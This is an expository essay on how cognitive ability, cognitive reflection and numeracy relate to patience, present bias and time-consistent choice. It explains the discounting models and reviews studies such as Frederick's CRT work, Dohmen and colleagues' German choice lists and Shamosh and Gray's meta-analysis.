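# Cognitive Ability, Patience and Time-Consistent Choice

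## Patience, present bias and cognitive ability defined

People differ in how long they will wait for a larger reward. Psychologists call the loss of a reward's value with delay *delay discounting*, and economists study the same behaviour under the names time preference and intertemporal choice. Researchers in both fields have found that people who score higher on intelligence tests are, on average, more willing to wait. Shamosh and Gray (2008), in *Delay discounting and intelligence*, pooled 24 studies and found an average correlation of −0.23 between intelligence and the steepness of discounting. Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2009), in *Are Risk Aversion and Impatience Related to Cognitive Ability?*, found a weaker correlation of −0.12 in a representative sample of adults in Germany.

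Economists suspected a link between patience and cognitive ability before intelligence tests existed. John Rae, a Scottish economist, argued in 1834 that saving depended partly on self-restraint, which he traced to "the extent of the intellectual powers" and the habits of reflection that came with them. Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk suggested in 1889 that people may lack the ability to imagine their future wants, or the will to try. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) recount this history in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*. The approach changed in 1937, when Paul Samuelson published a model that combined all these motives into one number, the discount rate.

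### Discount factors and discount rates

Samuelson's model is now called exponential discounting. In its simplest form it is

V = A × δᵗ

where V is what a future reward is worth to a person today, A is the size of the reward, t is the number of periods she must wait, and δ (delta) is the discount factor, the fraction of value that survives each further period. If δ is 0.9 per year, 100 euros in one year is worth 90 euros today, and 100 euros in two years is worth 81.

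The discount rate expresses the same information as a percentage. Frederick and colleagues write δ = 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ (rho) is the rate, so a δ of 0.9 means a rate of about 11% a year. Other economists define the rate as 1 − δ, which gives 10% in this example. The two definitions give nearly the same number when rates are low. Under either definition, a high rate means impatience, and "patience" below means only a low rate.

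Samuelson called it arbitrary to assume that people choose this way, and he did not recommend that they do. Economists generally do not regard a low δ as a mistake. Someone who would truly rather have 100 euros now than 150 next year makes no error of logic or arithmetic by taking the 100.

### From a choice list to a rate

Nobody can observe δ directly, so experimenters infer it from choices. The standard tool in economics is the choice list, a table in which each row offers a choice between a fixed early payment and a later payment that increases down the table.

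Dohmen and colleagues used such a list with 500 people, whom interviewers visited at home. Every row offered €100 today or a larger sum in twelve months. The later sum started at about €102.50, equivalent to 2.5% annual interest compounded twice a year, and each further row raised the interest by another 2.5 percentage points. Nearly everyone can be expected to take the €100 when the later sum is barely larger. At some row a person decides that the wait is worth it, and that row brackets her discount rate. The formula is

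100 × (1 + r/2)² = Y

where Y is the later sum in a given row and r is the annual rate that makes it exactly as attractive as €100 now. Putting in the last sum she refused gives a lower bound for her rate, and the first sum she accepted gives an upper bound. The median participant's rate lay between 27.5% and 30%, which means turning down roughly €129 in a year's time and accepting roughly €132. Some people preferred the €100 even in the last row. For them the list yields only a floor: their rate is at least as high as the highest one on offer.

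Participants knew that a random draw would pick one row and that one person in seven would receive the payment they had chosen there, so misreporting could only lose them money. The researchers mailed every payment as a cheque, including the payments for "today", because people who doubt that an experimenter will still be around in a year will take the early money however patient they are.

Turning the switching row into a discount rate takes assumptions that matter for any comparison between people of different ability. One is that twice the money brings twice the satisfaction. Cheung (2024), in *Time Preference*, gives the example of someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow. She may dislike waiting, or she may have little use for a second apple, and a researcher who ignores the second possibility will overstate her impatience.

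The other assumption is that people spend money when it arrives. Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1928 that anyone who can borrow and lend at some interest rate ought to judge dated payments by that rate, however impatient he is to consume, since he can swap one payment for the other. A participant who understands this might therefore switch from the earlier payment to the later one at the bank's rate, which would reveal nothing about his own discount rate. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Time Preferences*, raise this objection to the whole method, though more than 60% of the papers they surveyed use it. Choices between dated sums of money are at best an indirect measure of how people weigh present against future satisfaction.

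### Rates that fall with delay

Exponential discounting applies a single rate to all delays, and people's answers do not fit it well. In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would need in a month, a year or ten years to be as happy as with $15 now. The median answers were $20, $50 and $100. Frederick and colleagues calculate that these answers imply annual discount rates of 345% over one month, 120% over one year and 19% over ten years.

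Psychologists usually describe this pattern with a hyperbolic formula:

V = A / (1 + k × t)

V, A and t are defined as before, and k sets how steeply a person discounts. The value drops quickly at first and more slowly later. With k = 0.25 per week, a reward of 100 loses 20 in the first week but less than 6 in the fifth.

Economists more often use the beta-delta formula, also called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which David Laibson applied to individual choice in 1997:

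V = A if the reward is immediate
V = β × δᵗ × A if it comes after any delay

Here δ is the discount factor as before, and β (beta) is a one-time penalty on everything that is not immediate. If β = 1, there is no penalty and the formula is Samuelson's again. A person with β below 1 has a *present bias*. In *Intertemporal Choice*, Ericson and Laibson (2018) give the resulting discount rates as 1 − βδ between now and the next period, and only 1 − δ between consecutive later periods.

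The word "bias" is disputed. Gülüm Taş, Maknoon and Rezaei (2026), in *Time's Influence*, treat present bias as a distortion of judgment and collect strategies for reducing it. Ericson and Laibson prefer "present-focused" for the wider family of models in which people favour the present, because they think calling the behaviour a "bias" prejudges it as a mistake.

### Impatience without inconsistency, and the reverse

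A person makes *time-consistent* choices if she keeps to her plan for dated rewards when the dates arrive and nothing else has changed. Someone who planned to exercise on Friday but stays home with a twisted ankle has not been inconsistent, because she had not planned to exercise while injured.

The beta-delta formula shows that patience and time consistency are different, though they are easily confused. Ana, for example, has a β of 0.7 and a weekly δ of 1. Offered 100 today or 120 in a week, she values the later sum at 0.7 × 120 = 84 and takes the 100. Offered 100 in four weeks or 120 in five, she multiplies both by 0.7, gets 70 and 84, and chooses the 120. Four weeks later, the 100 is available immediately and the 120 is still a week away, so she values them at 100 and 84 and switches to the 100.

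Ben has no present bias, so his β is 1, but his δ is 0.8 per week. He values 120 in a week at 96, so he takes 100 today, as Ana did. For the choice between 100 in four weeks and 120 in five, he multiplies 100 by 0.8 four times and 120 by 0.8 five times. This gives about 41 and 39, so he again picks the sooner reward, and he sticks to that choice when the date comes. But he is far more impatient than Ana over long periods. She values 100 a year from now at 70, while he values it at less than a tenth of a penny.

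The table adds two more people. One is patient and consistent, and the other has Ana's β and Ben's δ. Each cell shows how much the person values the sooner and the later reward when asked.

| | 100 today or 120 in a week | 100 in four weeks or 120 in five | When the four weeks are up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara: β = 1, δ = 0.95 | 100 against 114: waits | 81 against 93: plans to wait | Waits, as planned |
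| Ana: β = 0.7, δ = 1 | 100 against 84: takes 100 | 70 against 84: plans to wait | Takes 100, against her plan |
| Ben: β = 1, δ = 0.8 | 100 against 96: takes 100 | 41 against 39: plans to take 100 | Takes 100, as planned |
| Dov: β = 0.7, δ = 0.8 | 100 against 67: takes 100 | 29 against 28: plans to take 100 | Takes 100, as planned |

Dov is as present-biased as Ana, but this pair of offers does not reveal it. With a gap of one week, a reversal appears only when the ratio of the sooner reward to the later one lies between βδ and δ. For Dov, those limits are 0.56 and 0.8, but the ratio here is 100/120, or 0.83. If the later reward were 130, the ratio would be 0.77, and he would plan to wait but then take the sooner reward, as Ana does. An experiment that offers only a few amounts can therefore miss much of the present bias.

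Ben never reverses because he discounts exponentially. For him, the value of 120 a week later relative to 100 a week sooner is always 1.2 × δ. The time until the first payment cancels out, so it cannot affect his choice. In the hyperbolic formula it does not cancel. Someone with k = 0.25 per week prefers the 120 when the 100 is more than a week away, is indifferent at exactly one week, and prefers the 100 during the final week, before it is available. Ana switches to the 100 only when she can have it immediately.

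Cheung points out that differences in δ predict how near-sighted or far-sighted people are in general, but do not predict that they will give in to temptation or struggle with self-control. Only a model that allows reversals predicts that. The same holds for choices that don't involve money. Ericson and Laibson use the example of exercise, which takes effort now and brings a benefit later. Suppose the effort has a value of −8 and the benefit a value of 10. With β = 0.7 and δ = 1, exercise today is worth −8 + 0.7 × 10 = −1, so Ana naps. Exercise tomorrow is worth 0.7 × (10 − 8) = 1.4, so she intends to do it then, but when tomorrow comes it is worth −1 again. If she foresees this, she may give up some flexibility to commit herself, for instance by arranging to meet a friend at the gym. Present-biased people can thus sometimes stick to a plan if they foresee their own bias and have a way to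 commit.

With a single choice list that begins today, an experimenter cannot distinguish Ana from someone who is merely impatient. On the German list, she would want about €143 in a year to give up €100 now, which looks like an annual rate of 39%, but her rate between any two future dates is zero. To detect this, the experimenter needs a second list in which both payments are in the future.

Even a β measured from two lists at one sitting is only indirect evidence about time-consistent choice. Many people say they would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30. Frederick and colleagues note that researchers tend to assume these people would switch to the $100 if asked again a month later, which is true only if their way of discounting stays the same in the meantime. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, asked the same people at different dates, and at least half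 kept to their earlier choices. Among those who did not, about half had shown no reversal between near and distant rewards at a single sitting, so present bias is unlikely to be the main reason they changed their minds.

### What the ability tests measure

Cognitive ability here means what tests of reasoning, memory, vocabulary and mental speed measure together. An IQ test combines such tasks and scores people relative to others. The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale is one of the most widely used, and the version Dohmen and colleagues drew on had six verbal and five non-verbal parts. They used short equivalents of two of these 11 parts. In one, people had 90 seconds to match as many unfamiliar symbols as possible to digits, using a key on the screen. In the other, they had 90 seconds to name as many animals as they could. Both tasks depend heavily on mental speed, and animal naming also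 draws on education and experience.

Scores on the two tasks correlated at 0.41, although the tasks seem to have little in common. This is typical, since people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The statistical factor that captures what scores on many different tests share is called g. A two-task average like the German one is a rough measure of g.

The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which Shane Frederick introduced in 2005, is a handful of problems that each have an intuitive but wrong answer. A good score requires some skill with numbers and the habit of checking answers that feel right. Numeracy tests measure how well people understand and use numbers, including percentages and interest.

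These last two are more closely related to the choice lists than vocabulary or symbol matching is. A numerate person choosing between €100 now and €132 in a year can work out that the second offer pays far more than any savings account. Someone who cannot do the sum has to rely on intuition. The two people may choose differently even if they dislike waiting equally.

### How to read a small correlation

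A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Intelligence correlates negatively with *discounting* and therefore positively with *patience*, so the figures at the start of this section become 0.23 and 0.12 for patience.

Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one trait that goes along with the other. That is about 5% for 0.23 and 1.4% for 0.12. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, offered a translation that needs less statistics. Pick two people at random. If both traits follow the normal bell curve jointly, the chance that the abler of the two is also the more patient is

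1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where arcsin is the inverse of the sine function, in radians, and π is 3.14159. With no correlation the formula gives 50%, a coin toss. An r of 0.12 gives about 54%, and 0.23 gives about 57%. For comparison, Wuensch (2015), in the teaching handout *CL*, applies it to the heights of fathers and sons, where the correlation is 0.40: if Joe is taller than Sam, the chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's son is 63%. Guessing who is more patient from an IQ score is thus a much worse bet than guessing who has the taller son from the height of the father, and that is not a very good bet either.

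The same correlations look more substantial in group averages. The most able fifth of a population averages about 2.8 standard deviations (a measure of spread around the average) above the least able fifth. With r = 0.23, the expected gap in patience between these groups is 2.8 × 0.23, or about 0.64 standard deviations. That gap might matter to an insurer or a pension fund, even though it is of very little use for predicting any one customer's patience.

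Measurement error also pulls correlations towards zero. Two short tests and one choice list are imprecise measures, and a person who repeated them next month would not score the same. If each measure had a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people, then an observed correlation of 0.23 would imply a true correlation of about 0.33. The accuracy of this correction depends on the accuracy of the reliability estimates.

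According to Cohen and colleagues, measures of time preference almost always explain less than 5% of the variation in behaviour such as saving, a correlation below about 0.22. The link between intelligence and patience in the pooled studies is therefore about as strong as the links between patience and the behaviour it should in theory govern.

### What the evidence has to keep apart

Suppose a study finds that people with higher test scores more often pass up €100 today for a larger sum next year. They might be more patient, with a higher δ. In that case they should need less extra money to wait than other people do, whether the earlier payment is due today or in six months.

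Abler people might instead be less present-biased, with a β nearer to 1. They should then choose the later payment more often than others only when the earlier one is immediate, and they should be more likely to keep to their plans when the date arrives.

Alternatively, higher scorers might make fewer errors. Their choices would then be more consistent when an experimenter repeats the questions, and some of the apparent impatience of lower scorers would come from misread rows, arithmetic mistakes or inattention rather than from how much they mind waiting.

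## Cognitive reflection and numeracy

The Cognitive Reflection Test began with one puzzle. Someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball, and the price of the bat is a dollar higher than that of the ball. The puzzle asks for the price of the ball, which is 5 cents, though 10 cents comes to mind first. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. In a study at Princeton that used both real and hypothetical rewards, people who answered 10 cents were less patient than people who answered 5. In *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, Frederick (2005) added two more problems with tempting wrong answers to make a three-question test that takes a minute or two.

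In one of the added problems, 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, and the question is how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. The correct answer is 5 minutes, because the machines work at the same time, but many people say 100. In the other, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, and the question is when it covered half the lake. The correct answer is day 47, one doubling earlier, but the tempting answer is day 24.

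Frederick had several reasons to think that the wrong answer usually comes to mind first. The tempting answers were by far the most common mistakes. People who solved the bat-and-ball problem had often written 10 cents in the margin and crossed it out, but nobody had crossed out 5 cents and answered 10. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of people would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 guessed 62%, presumably because they had noticed the trap.

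Over 26 months from January 2003, 3,428 people took the test in 35 separate studies. Most were American undergraduates who earned $8 for completing a 45-minute questionnaire. The average score was 1.24 out of 3. A third of respondents scored 0 and 17% scored 3. Average scores ranged from 0.57 at the University of Toledo to 2.18 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Frederick mostly compared people who scored 0 with those who scored 3. People who scored 1 or 2 typically gave intermediate answers. Since many respondents came from selective universities, he expected the differences between the groups to be larger in the general population than in his sample.

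### Which choices separate high and low scorers

The questionnaires included 17 questions about time, though no single study used them all. Eight offered a choice between money now and more money later. The table lists these eight by the annual compound return from waiting. For example, someone who waits a month for $3,800 instead of taking $3,400 now gains 11.8%, which is 280% a year when compounded monthly. The returns on the yearly payments assume that the first payment arrives after a year.

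| Offer | Annual return from waiting | Waited, score 0 | Waited, score 3 | People asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,400 this month or $3,800 next month | 280% | 35% | 60% | 807 |
| $100 now or $140 next year | 40% | 22% | 37% | 706 |
| $40 now or $1,000 in ten years | 38% | 50% | 59% | 218 |
| $100 now or $1,100 in ten years | 27% | 47% | 57% | 491 |
| $9 now or $100 in ten years | 27% | 40% | 46% | 641 |
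| $400 now or $100 a year for ten years | 21% | 64% | 72% | 87 |
| $100 now or $20 a year for seven years | 9% | 28% | 43% | 88 |
| $1,000 now or $100 a year for 25 years | 9% | 52% | 49% | 394 |

The gaps between high and low scorers for the $3,800 and the $140 are far too large to be due to chance. Of the other gaps, only the one for the $1,100 passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the null results are weak evidence that the two groups choose alike. The gap for the $20 payments is 15 points, the same as for the $140, but only 88 people answered, so a gap that size could easily be due to chance. The 25-year payments are a better test because nearly 400 people chose, and high scorers waited no more often than low scorers.

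Other questions did not involve money or involved it in a different form. Frederick offered a 30-minute massage in two weeks or a 45-minute one in November, and 28% of low scorers and 27% of high scorers chose the longer massage. If they had a bad tooth, 59% of low scorers and 65% of high scorers would have it pulled today instead of suffering for two more weeks, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups said they procrastinated more than their peers, by almost exactly the same amount. But low scorers would pay an average of $4.54 to have a book shipped overnight instead of waiting two weeks, while high scorers would pay only $2.18. In a question with real money at stake, low scorers would accept as little as $116 in four days instead of $170 in two months, while high scorers wanted at least $133.

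Men score higher on the test than women, a difference that Brañas-Garza, Kujal and Lenkei (2015) also found in *Cognitive Reflection Test* across 118 studies with 44,558 participants. Two-thirds of Frederick's high scorers were men and two-thirds of his low scorers were women, but this imbalance does not explain the gaps between the two groups. Among men, 39% of low scorers and 60% of high scorers waited for the $3,800, compared with 39% and 67% among women.

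To compare the CRT with other tests, Frederick computed the proportion of patient answers that each person gave. This index correlated at 0.12 with CRT scores and, among 837 people, at 0.00 with the Wonderlic, a 12-minute intelligence test that employers use. The index is crude because it gives equal weight to choices about a massage and a 280% return, and because different people answered different questions. In *The relationship between intertemporal choice and following the path of least resistance*, Shenhav, Rand and Greene (2017) found a stronger link with a purely monetary measure. They estimated discount rates from nine hypothetical choices, such as $34 today or $50 in 30 days. Among 2,286 people, those who solved more CRT problems discounted less steeply, with a correlation of 0.25.

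Shenhav and colleagues also gave 321 of their participants a vocabulary test and a test of abstract reasoning. Neither was related to discounting (the correlations were 0.07 and 0.03), but the CRT still was (0.16). A sample of 321 is too small to rule out a link as weak as the one Dohmen and colleagues found in Germany. Still, in both studies a few trick questions predicted patience and a conventional intelligence test did not.

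### Why the gap may not be a difference in patience

Frederick argues that a thoughtful person can find good reasons to want more than the market rate of interest. The payer might default, inflation will reduce the value of the money, interest rates could rise, and she may be richer in ten years and need the money less. Together these reasons could justify taking $9 now over $100 in ten years, which means giving up a return of 27% a year, but not turning down 280% a year. Reflection should therefore make people more willing to wait when the return is enormous and make little difference when the case for waiting is merely good, which is roughly what the table shows.

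The return on waiting for the $3,800 is so high that even a very impatient person does better to wait, provided she can borrow and trusts the payer. With a credit card that charges 2% a month, she could borrow $3,400 today, spend it, repay $3,468 when the $3,800 arrives, and keep $332. People who take the $3,400 may not have noticed how good the other offer is. Reeck and colleagues (2017), in *Search predicts and changes patience in intertemporal choice*, found experimentally that how people examine options affects their choices. They unobtrusively steered some participants towards comparing the two options with each other and others towards evaluating each option as a whole. The first group discounted the future substantially less, though most participants said the manipulation had not affected their choices.

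*Pure time preference* is economists' term for caring less about a satisfaction merely because it comes later. Frederick included the massage and the tooth to measure it, because people cannot answer those questions by working out an interest rate. If high scorers were more patient in this sense, they should have chosen the longer massage more often, but they did not. Answers to the shipping question may show a difference. Frederick interprets the low scorers' $4.54 as a sign that waiting for something they want bothers them more, but it could also be another case of accepting a poor price without thinking about it. He leaves open whether reflection is related to pure time preference, and his data do not settle it.

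### Reflection or arithmetic

People can get the bat-and-ball problem wrong by accepting the intuitive answer, 10 cents, or by rejecting it and then miscalculating. Frederick thought that nearly everyone who rejected it would solve the problem. Sinayev and Peters (2015) tested this in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* with a diverse online sample of 1,413 Americans. Of these, 78% answered 10 cents, 14% gave the correct answer of 5 cents, and 8% gave another number. So more than a third of those who did not answer 10 cents still got the problem wrong.

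Sinayev and Peters used this to split the CRT into two scores. The reflection score is the share of answers that avoid the tempting number, and the calculation score is the share of those answers that are correct. They also gave a separate numeracy test. In a second sample, an online panel of nearly 1,500 American adults, participants could have their payment for a survey mailed at once or receive 10% more ten days later. The extra money was only a couple of dollars, but it amounted to a return of over 3,000% a year. People with higher numeracy scores chose to wait more often, but people with higher reflection scores did not.

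This contradicts Frederick's account. Sinayev and Peters suggest this may be because Frederick's participants made mostly hypothetical choices. When real money is at stake, perhaps everyone reflects enough that only skill with numbers makes a difference. This is plausible, but one yes-or-no question and a reflection score from three problems are weak evidence that reflection plays no part.

The wider literature has moved back and forth between the two views. Attali and Bar-Hillel (2020), in *The false allure of fast lures*, argued that the tempting answers add nothing and that the CRT is a maths test like any other. Otero, Salgado and Moscoso (2022), in *Cognitive reflection, cognitive intelligence, and cognitive abilities*, pooled up to 44 samples and 20,307 people for each ability they examined. General intelligence and numerical ability together accounted for 69% of the variation in cognitive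 reflection scores, and they found no sign of a separate reflection factor. Results were similar for verbal reflection tests. That is a problem for verbal versions such as the one in Thomson and Oppenheimer's *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test* (2016), which seems to rely less on numeracy. A separate capacity for reflection, if it exists, ought to be easier to detect with a test that has little arithmetic.

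The opposing camps then worked together on *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024). It was an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree agree on a test in advance, and it brought Attali and Bar-Hillel together with Frederick and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They gave 4,407 people eight CRT problems and eight equally hard maths problems without tempting answers, taken from the American entrance examination for graduate school. Participants then answered three questions about choosing between a smaller sooner reward and a larger later one, and six about gambles. Among people with the same maths score, a CRT score one standard deviation higher went with a preference score 0.23 standard deviations higher. Among people with the same CRT score, the corresponding figure for the maths test was 0.09.

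Meyer and colleagues also told participants which problems they had missed and let them try again, which raised the average from 2.7 correct answers to 3.9. The second score should reflect mathematical skill better, because it no longer penalises people who could do the sum but hadn't stopped to check. If skill explained the link between test scores and time and risk preferences, the second score should have predicted those preferences at least as well as the first. It predicted numeracy and maths scores better, but it added nothing to the prediction of time and risk preferences once the first score was known. Whether people caught the mistake without help did predict those preferences.

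These findings conflict less than they seem to. Even in the joint study, CRT and maths scores correlated at 0.88 after correction for measurement error, so they shared about 77% of their variation. Most of what the CRT measures is ordinary ability, and the dispute is about the remainder. The joint study gives good evidence that this remainder exists and predicts preferences, but weaker evidence that it predicts patience, since six of the nine preference questions were about risk.

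Glöckner and Jekel (2026), in *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, note that people who spend longer on the CRT problems are only slightly more likely to answer correctly (a correlation of 0.18), although a test of reflection should reward extra time. In their experiment, 249 people used imperfect clues to judge which of several options was better. High scorers chose better, but the same model of the decision process fitted high and low scorers, and high scorers seemed to apply the process more consistently. Familiarity with the problems could also distort scores, since the bat-and-ball problem has appeared in newspapers and lectures. However, *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test* (Meyer, Zhou and Frederick, 2023) reports little or no effect of repeated exposure among 14,053 online workers who had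 taken the CRT up to 25 times.

### Numeracy and the price of waiting

If people who cannot work out the interest rate in an offer judge it by feel, numerate people should wait more often when the return is high. Studies with separate numeracy tests mostly find such a link. Besides the paid choice in Sinayev and Peters, *The Role of Numeracy and Impulsivity in Intertemporal Choice and Decision Making* reports that both objective and self-rated numeracy correlated with people's choices between sooner and later rewards. Frederick's figures fit less well. His patience index correlated at only 0.04 with the maths part of the SAT, the American college entrance test, and at 0.15 with the verbal part. With 387 people, the difference could be due to chance, but the figures don't support the view that arithmetic alone explains the link between cognitive ability and patience.

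*Discount rate heterogeneity among older households* estimates discount rates from field data on households' behavior rather than from choice lists. The rates rose with education and numerical ability, so the people who were worst with numbers appeared to be the most patient, a result the paper describes as surprising. Earlier estimates from households' spending and assets had pointed in both directions, so field data do not clearly reverse the laboratory finding that numerate people are more patient. But the conflict is what one would expect if numerate people seem more patient in experiments partly because they understand the offers better, rather than because they care more about the future.

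### Underestimating compound interest

Numeracy also matters when people project growth. *Exponential-growth bias* is the tendency to underestimate how fast a sum grows when it earns interest on its interest. Many people calculate as if the interest were simple, adding the same amount every year. At 7% a year, 100 grows to about 1,500 after forty years with compound interest, but the simple-interest method gives only 380.

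Underestimating compound growth can make a patient person look impatient. Suppose Eva would give up 100 today for anything over 400 in forty years, which implies a discount rate of about 3.5% a year. A fund offers her 7%. She thinks her 100 would grow to only 380, so she spends the money instead. An economist who assumes she did the sum correctly will conclude that her discount rate is above 7%, at least twice its true value, when she has only misjudged what the fund would pay. The same mistake makes a long loan look cheaper than it is, so she may also borrow more than she would if she knew the cost. The bias matters most where people see a rate and must estimate the final sum themselves, as in retirement saving.

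When an experimenter states both sums, the bias can work in the opposite direction. A person who thinks in simple interest sees $1,100 in ten years for $100 today as a gain of $1,000 over ten years, or 100% a year. The true return is 27%, so she will overrate the ten-year offers. Everyone in Frederick's low group had missed the lily-pad problem, which tests compound growth, and everyone in his high group had solved it. If the low scorers overrated the long offers, that would help explain why the two groups look so alike at ten years. It would also explain why 47% of low scorers waited for the $1,100 but only 22% waited for $140 next year, which pays a higher return. But high scorers showed the same reversal, at 57% against 37%, so the bias cannot be the whole explanation. The reversal would also occur if people discount larger sums less, or if their discount rates fall with delay.

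The hyperbolic formula, A / (1 + k × t), gives the sum that would grow to A after t periods at a simple interest rate k. Someone who applies one constant rate to all delays but calculates simple interest will therefore look exactly like a hyperbolic discounter. Her falling discount rates would come from her arithmetic, and teaching her compound interest might make them disappear.

Separating exponential growth bias from patience requires measuring both in the same people. *Individual Preferences and the Exponential Growth Bias* does this for saving and consumption decisions, and also measures attitudes to risk. The design contains no immediate payments, so present bias cannot influence the results. This makes the comparison between growth bias and long-run patience cleaner, but does not show how much of what looks like present bias comes from misjudging growth.

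### Whether abler people's choices are the right ones

If people who think harder tend to wait, that may be evidence that waiting is correct, but the inference is disputed. The statistician Leonard Savage argued in 1954 that people who understand a choice better should give the rational answer more often, because a preference that breaks a principle of rational choice may not survive careful thought. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West extended the argument to ability in 2000. Researchers often defend an apparent error as a sensible answer to a different reading of the question, but Stanovich and West replied that the alternatives cannot be equally good if abler people give the textbook answer more often. The psychologist Robert Sternberg objected in the same year that people with high SAT scores "have no monopoly on quality of thinking and certainly no monopoly on truth."

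Frederick sides with Savage for some questions and not others. It seems sensible to copy a brilliant neighbour's choice of mortgage, but Einstein's liking for apples is no reason to prefer them to oranges. CRT scores in Frederick's surveys were unrelated to choices between apples and oranges or Pepsi and Coke. They did predict a preference for the *New Yorker* over *People* magazine, though few would call that a matter of correct reasoning. He also proposed a way to test whether people accept Sternberg's view that a high scorer's choice carries no authority: show them the test scores of those who chose each option and see whether they change their minds. People who accept Sternberg's view should not.

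The case for waiting has to rest on the terms of the offer. Taking $3,400 now over $3,800 next month is a mistake for anyone who can borrow at ordinary rates, even if the most intelligent people do it. No comparable argument shows that waiting for a longer massage is better than having a shorter one sooner. Researchers who want to mark answers right or wrong between these cases have to choose a cutoff. In *Four converging measures of temporal discounting*, Basile and Toplak (2015) gave 99 students 100 choices each and counted waiting as the better decision whenever the later sum paid at least 40% a year. Students with higher intelligence scores waited more often on this measure, as they did on three measures that did not mark any answer as better.

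But Basile and Toplak calculated their 40% as simple interest. By that method, taking $100 in ten years instead of $20 today just reaches 40% a year, because the $80 gain is four times the original sum, spread over ten years. Compounded, the return is about 17% a year. Frederick believed a thoughtful person might reasonably turn down 27% a year.

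## Intelligence tests in large samples and pooled studies

Most of the people who took Frederick's test were students, and several later researchers recruited participants online. These samples don't show how closely ability and patience are related in a whole population. Dohmen and colleagues set out to measure that in Germany in the summer of 2005, using interviews with 1,012 people aged 17 or older. A survey company picked 179 voting districts at random and a starting address in each, and its interviewers tried every third household from there.

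A computer randomly assigned each person to choose either between €100 today and a larger sum in a year, or between a lottery and a sure sum. Of the 532 people assigned to the choices about time, 500 took part. In the whole sample, 105 people refused the symbol-matching test of ability and 87 refused the animal-naming test. The main analysis of patience therefore covers 415 people. If people who expected to do badly were the most likely to refuse, the study lost some of its lowest scorers, which would make a link between ability and patience harder to detect.

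### One standard deviation of ability in euros

The rank correlation between ability and impatience was −0.124. A rank correlation compares people's order on the two measures instead of their raw scores, so a few extreme answers cannot dominate it.

Dohmen and colleagues estimated that people who scored one standard deviation higher switched to the later payment about 1.5 rows earlier. Each row adds 2.5 percentage points of annual interest, so the difference is a little under 4 points. For the median participant, this lowered the required return by 14.6% of its original value. Someone who would otherwise have required about €131 in a year would accept about €126.

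Each test predicted patience separately. Scoring one standard deviation higher was associated with switching 1.3 rows earlier for symbol matching and 1.1 rows earlier for animal naming. The estimate was larger for people over 45 (2.3 rows) than for younger people (1.1), and larger for men (1.7) than for women (1.2). These subgroups are too small to show that the differences are real.

People with higher scores were also more willing to take the lottery, and the correlation, 0.233, was almost twice the one for patience. Keidel, Rramani and colleagues (2021) point out in *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice* that methods which ignore attitudes to risk overestimate the discount rates of people who dislike risk. The German list ignores these attitudes, so some of the apparent impatience of low scorers could be dislike of risk. Nobody took part in both experiments, so the data cannot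 show how much.

Abler people may look more patient partly because they are quicker to see Ramsey's point about borrowing, but this explains little of the link between ability and patience, provided people reported their thinking accurately. At the end of the experiment, the interviewers asked people whether they had thought about market interest rates. About 37% said they had, and they switched more than five rows earlier than the others, but abler people were only slightly more likely to be among them. Among people with similar income, education and access to cash, the link with ability was 1.13 rows, and it fell to 0.96 when the researchers also took account of this answer.

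### What a single pair of dates leaves open

Because the earlier payment on the German list is always today, the switching point gives only the product β × δ, where δ is the discount factor for a whole year. If one person switches at €131, the product is 100/131, or 0.76. If someone whose cognitive ability is one standard deviation higher switches at €126, the product is 0.79.

Many pairs of β and δ fit these two numbers. If neither person has present bias, δ is 0.76 for her and 0.79 for him, and he is more patient at every date. If both have a δ of 0.95, then β is 0.80 for her and 0.83 for him, and he is less present-biased but no more patient when choosing between two future dates. More rows or more participants would measure the product βδ more precisely but would not separate β from δ.

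The German design may have muted present bias, because even the cheque for "today" came by post. If people treated a cheque arriving a few days later as delayed, β would apply to both payments and cancel out, so the result would mostly reflect δ. If they treated the cheque as equivalent to cash in hand, β would still affect their choices. The choices alone can't distinguish these two cases.

Asking about a second pair of dates separates present bias (β) from the monthly discount factor (δ). *Time Delay and Investment Decisions* (2020), a study in the Morogoro area of Tanzania, offered people 5,450 shillings (about $3) now or a larger sum in a month, and also 5,450 shillings in one month or a larger sum in two. Suppose a woman wants 7,000 shillings to wait in the first choice and 6,000 in the second. Her second answer gives a δ of 5,450/6,000, or 0.91. Her first gives β × δ, which is 5,450/7,000,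 or 0.78. Dividing 0.78 by 0.91 gives a β of 0.86.

Only a quarter of the Tanzanian participants showed the same discount rate in both choices. The other three-quarters were not all present-biased, since a person can also demand more for a delay that starts later than for one that starts today, and careless answers can produce a difference in either direction. Findings about ability from designs that compare the two choices are separate from the correlations below, which all come from choices that include an immediate payment or from pools of studies that mostly used such choices.

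### The pooled estimate and its weak points

Shamosh and Gray searched two databases and found 24 suitable studies, which gave 26 estimates of the link between intelligence and discounting. The average correlation, −0.23, comes from a random-effects model, which assumes that the true correlation differs from study to study and estimates its mean. That assumption is sensible because the studies range from children choosing sweets to adults choosing sums of money.

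Pooled results can mislead if researchers publish only positive findings. Shamosh and Gray found no evidence of this, although with only 26 estimates they could have missed a mild bias. Two large later studies cited by Keidel and colleagues are more reassuring. They found correlations of 0.17 to 0.28 and 0.27 to 0.31. Both had other primary aims, so the researchers had less reason to withhold a null result on intelligence.

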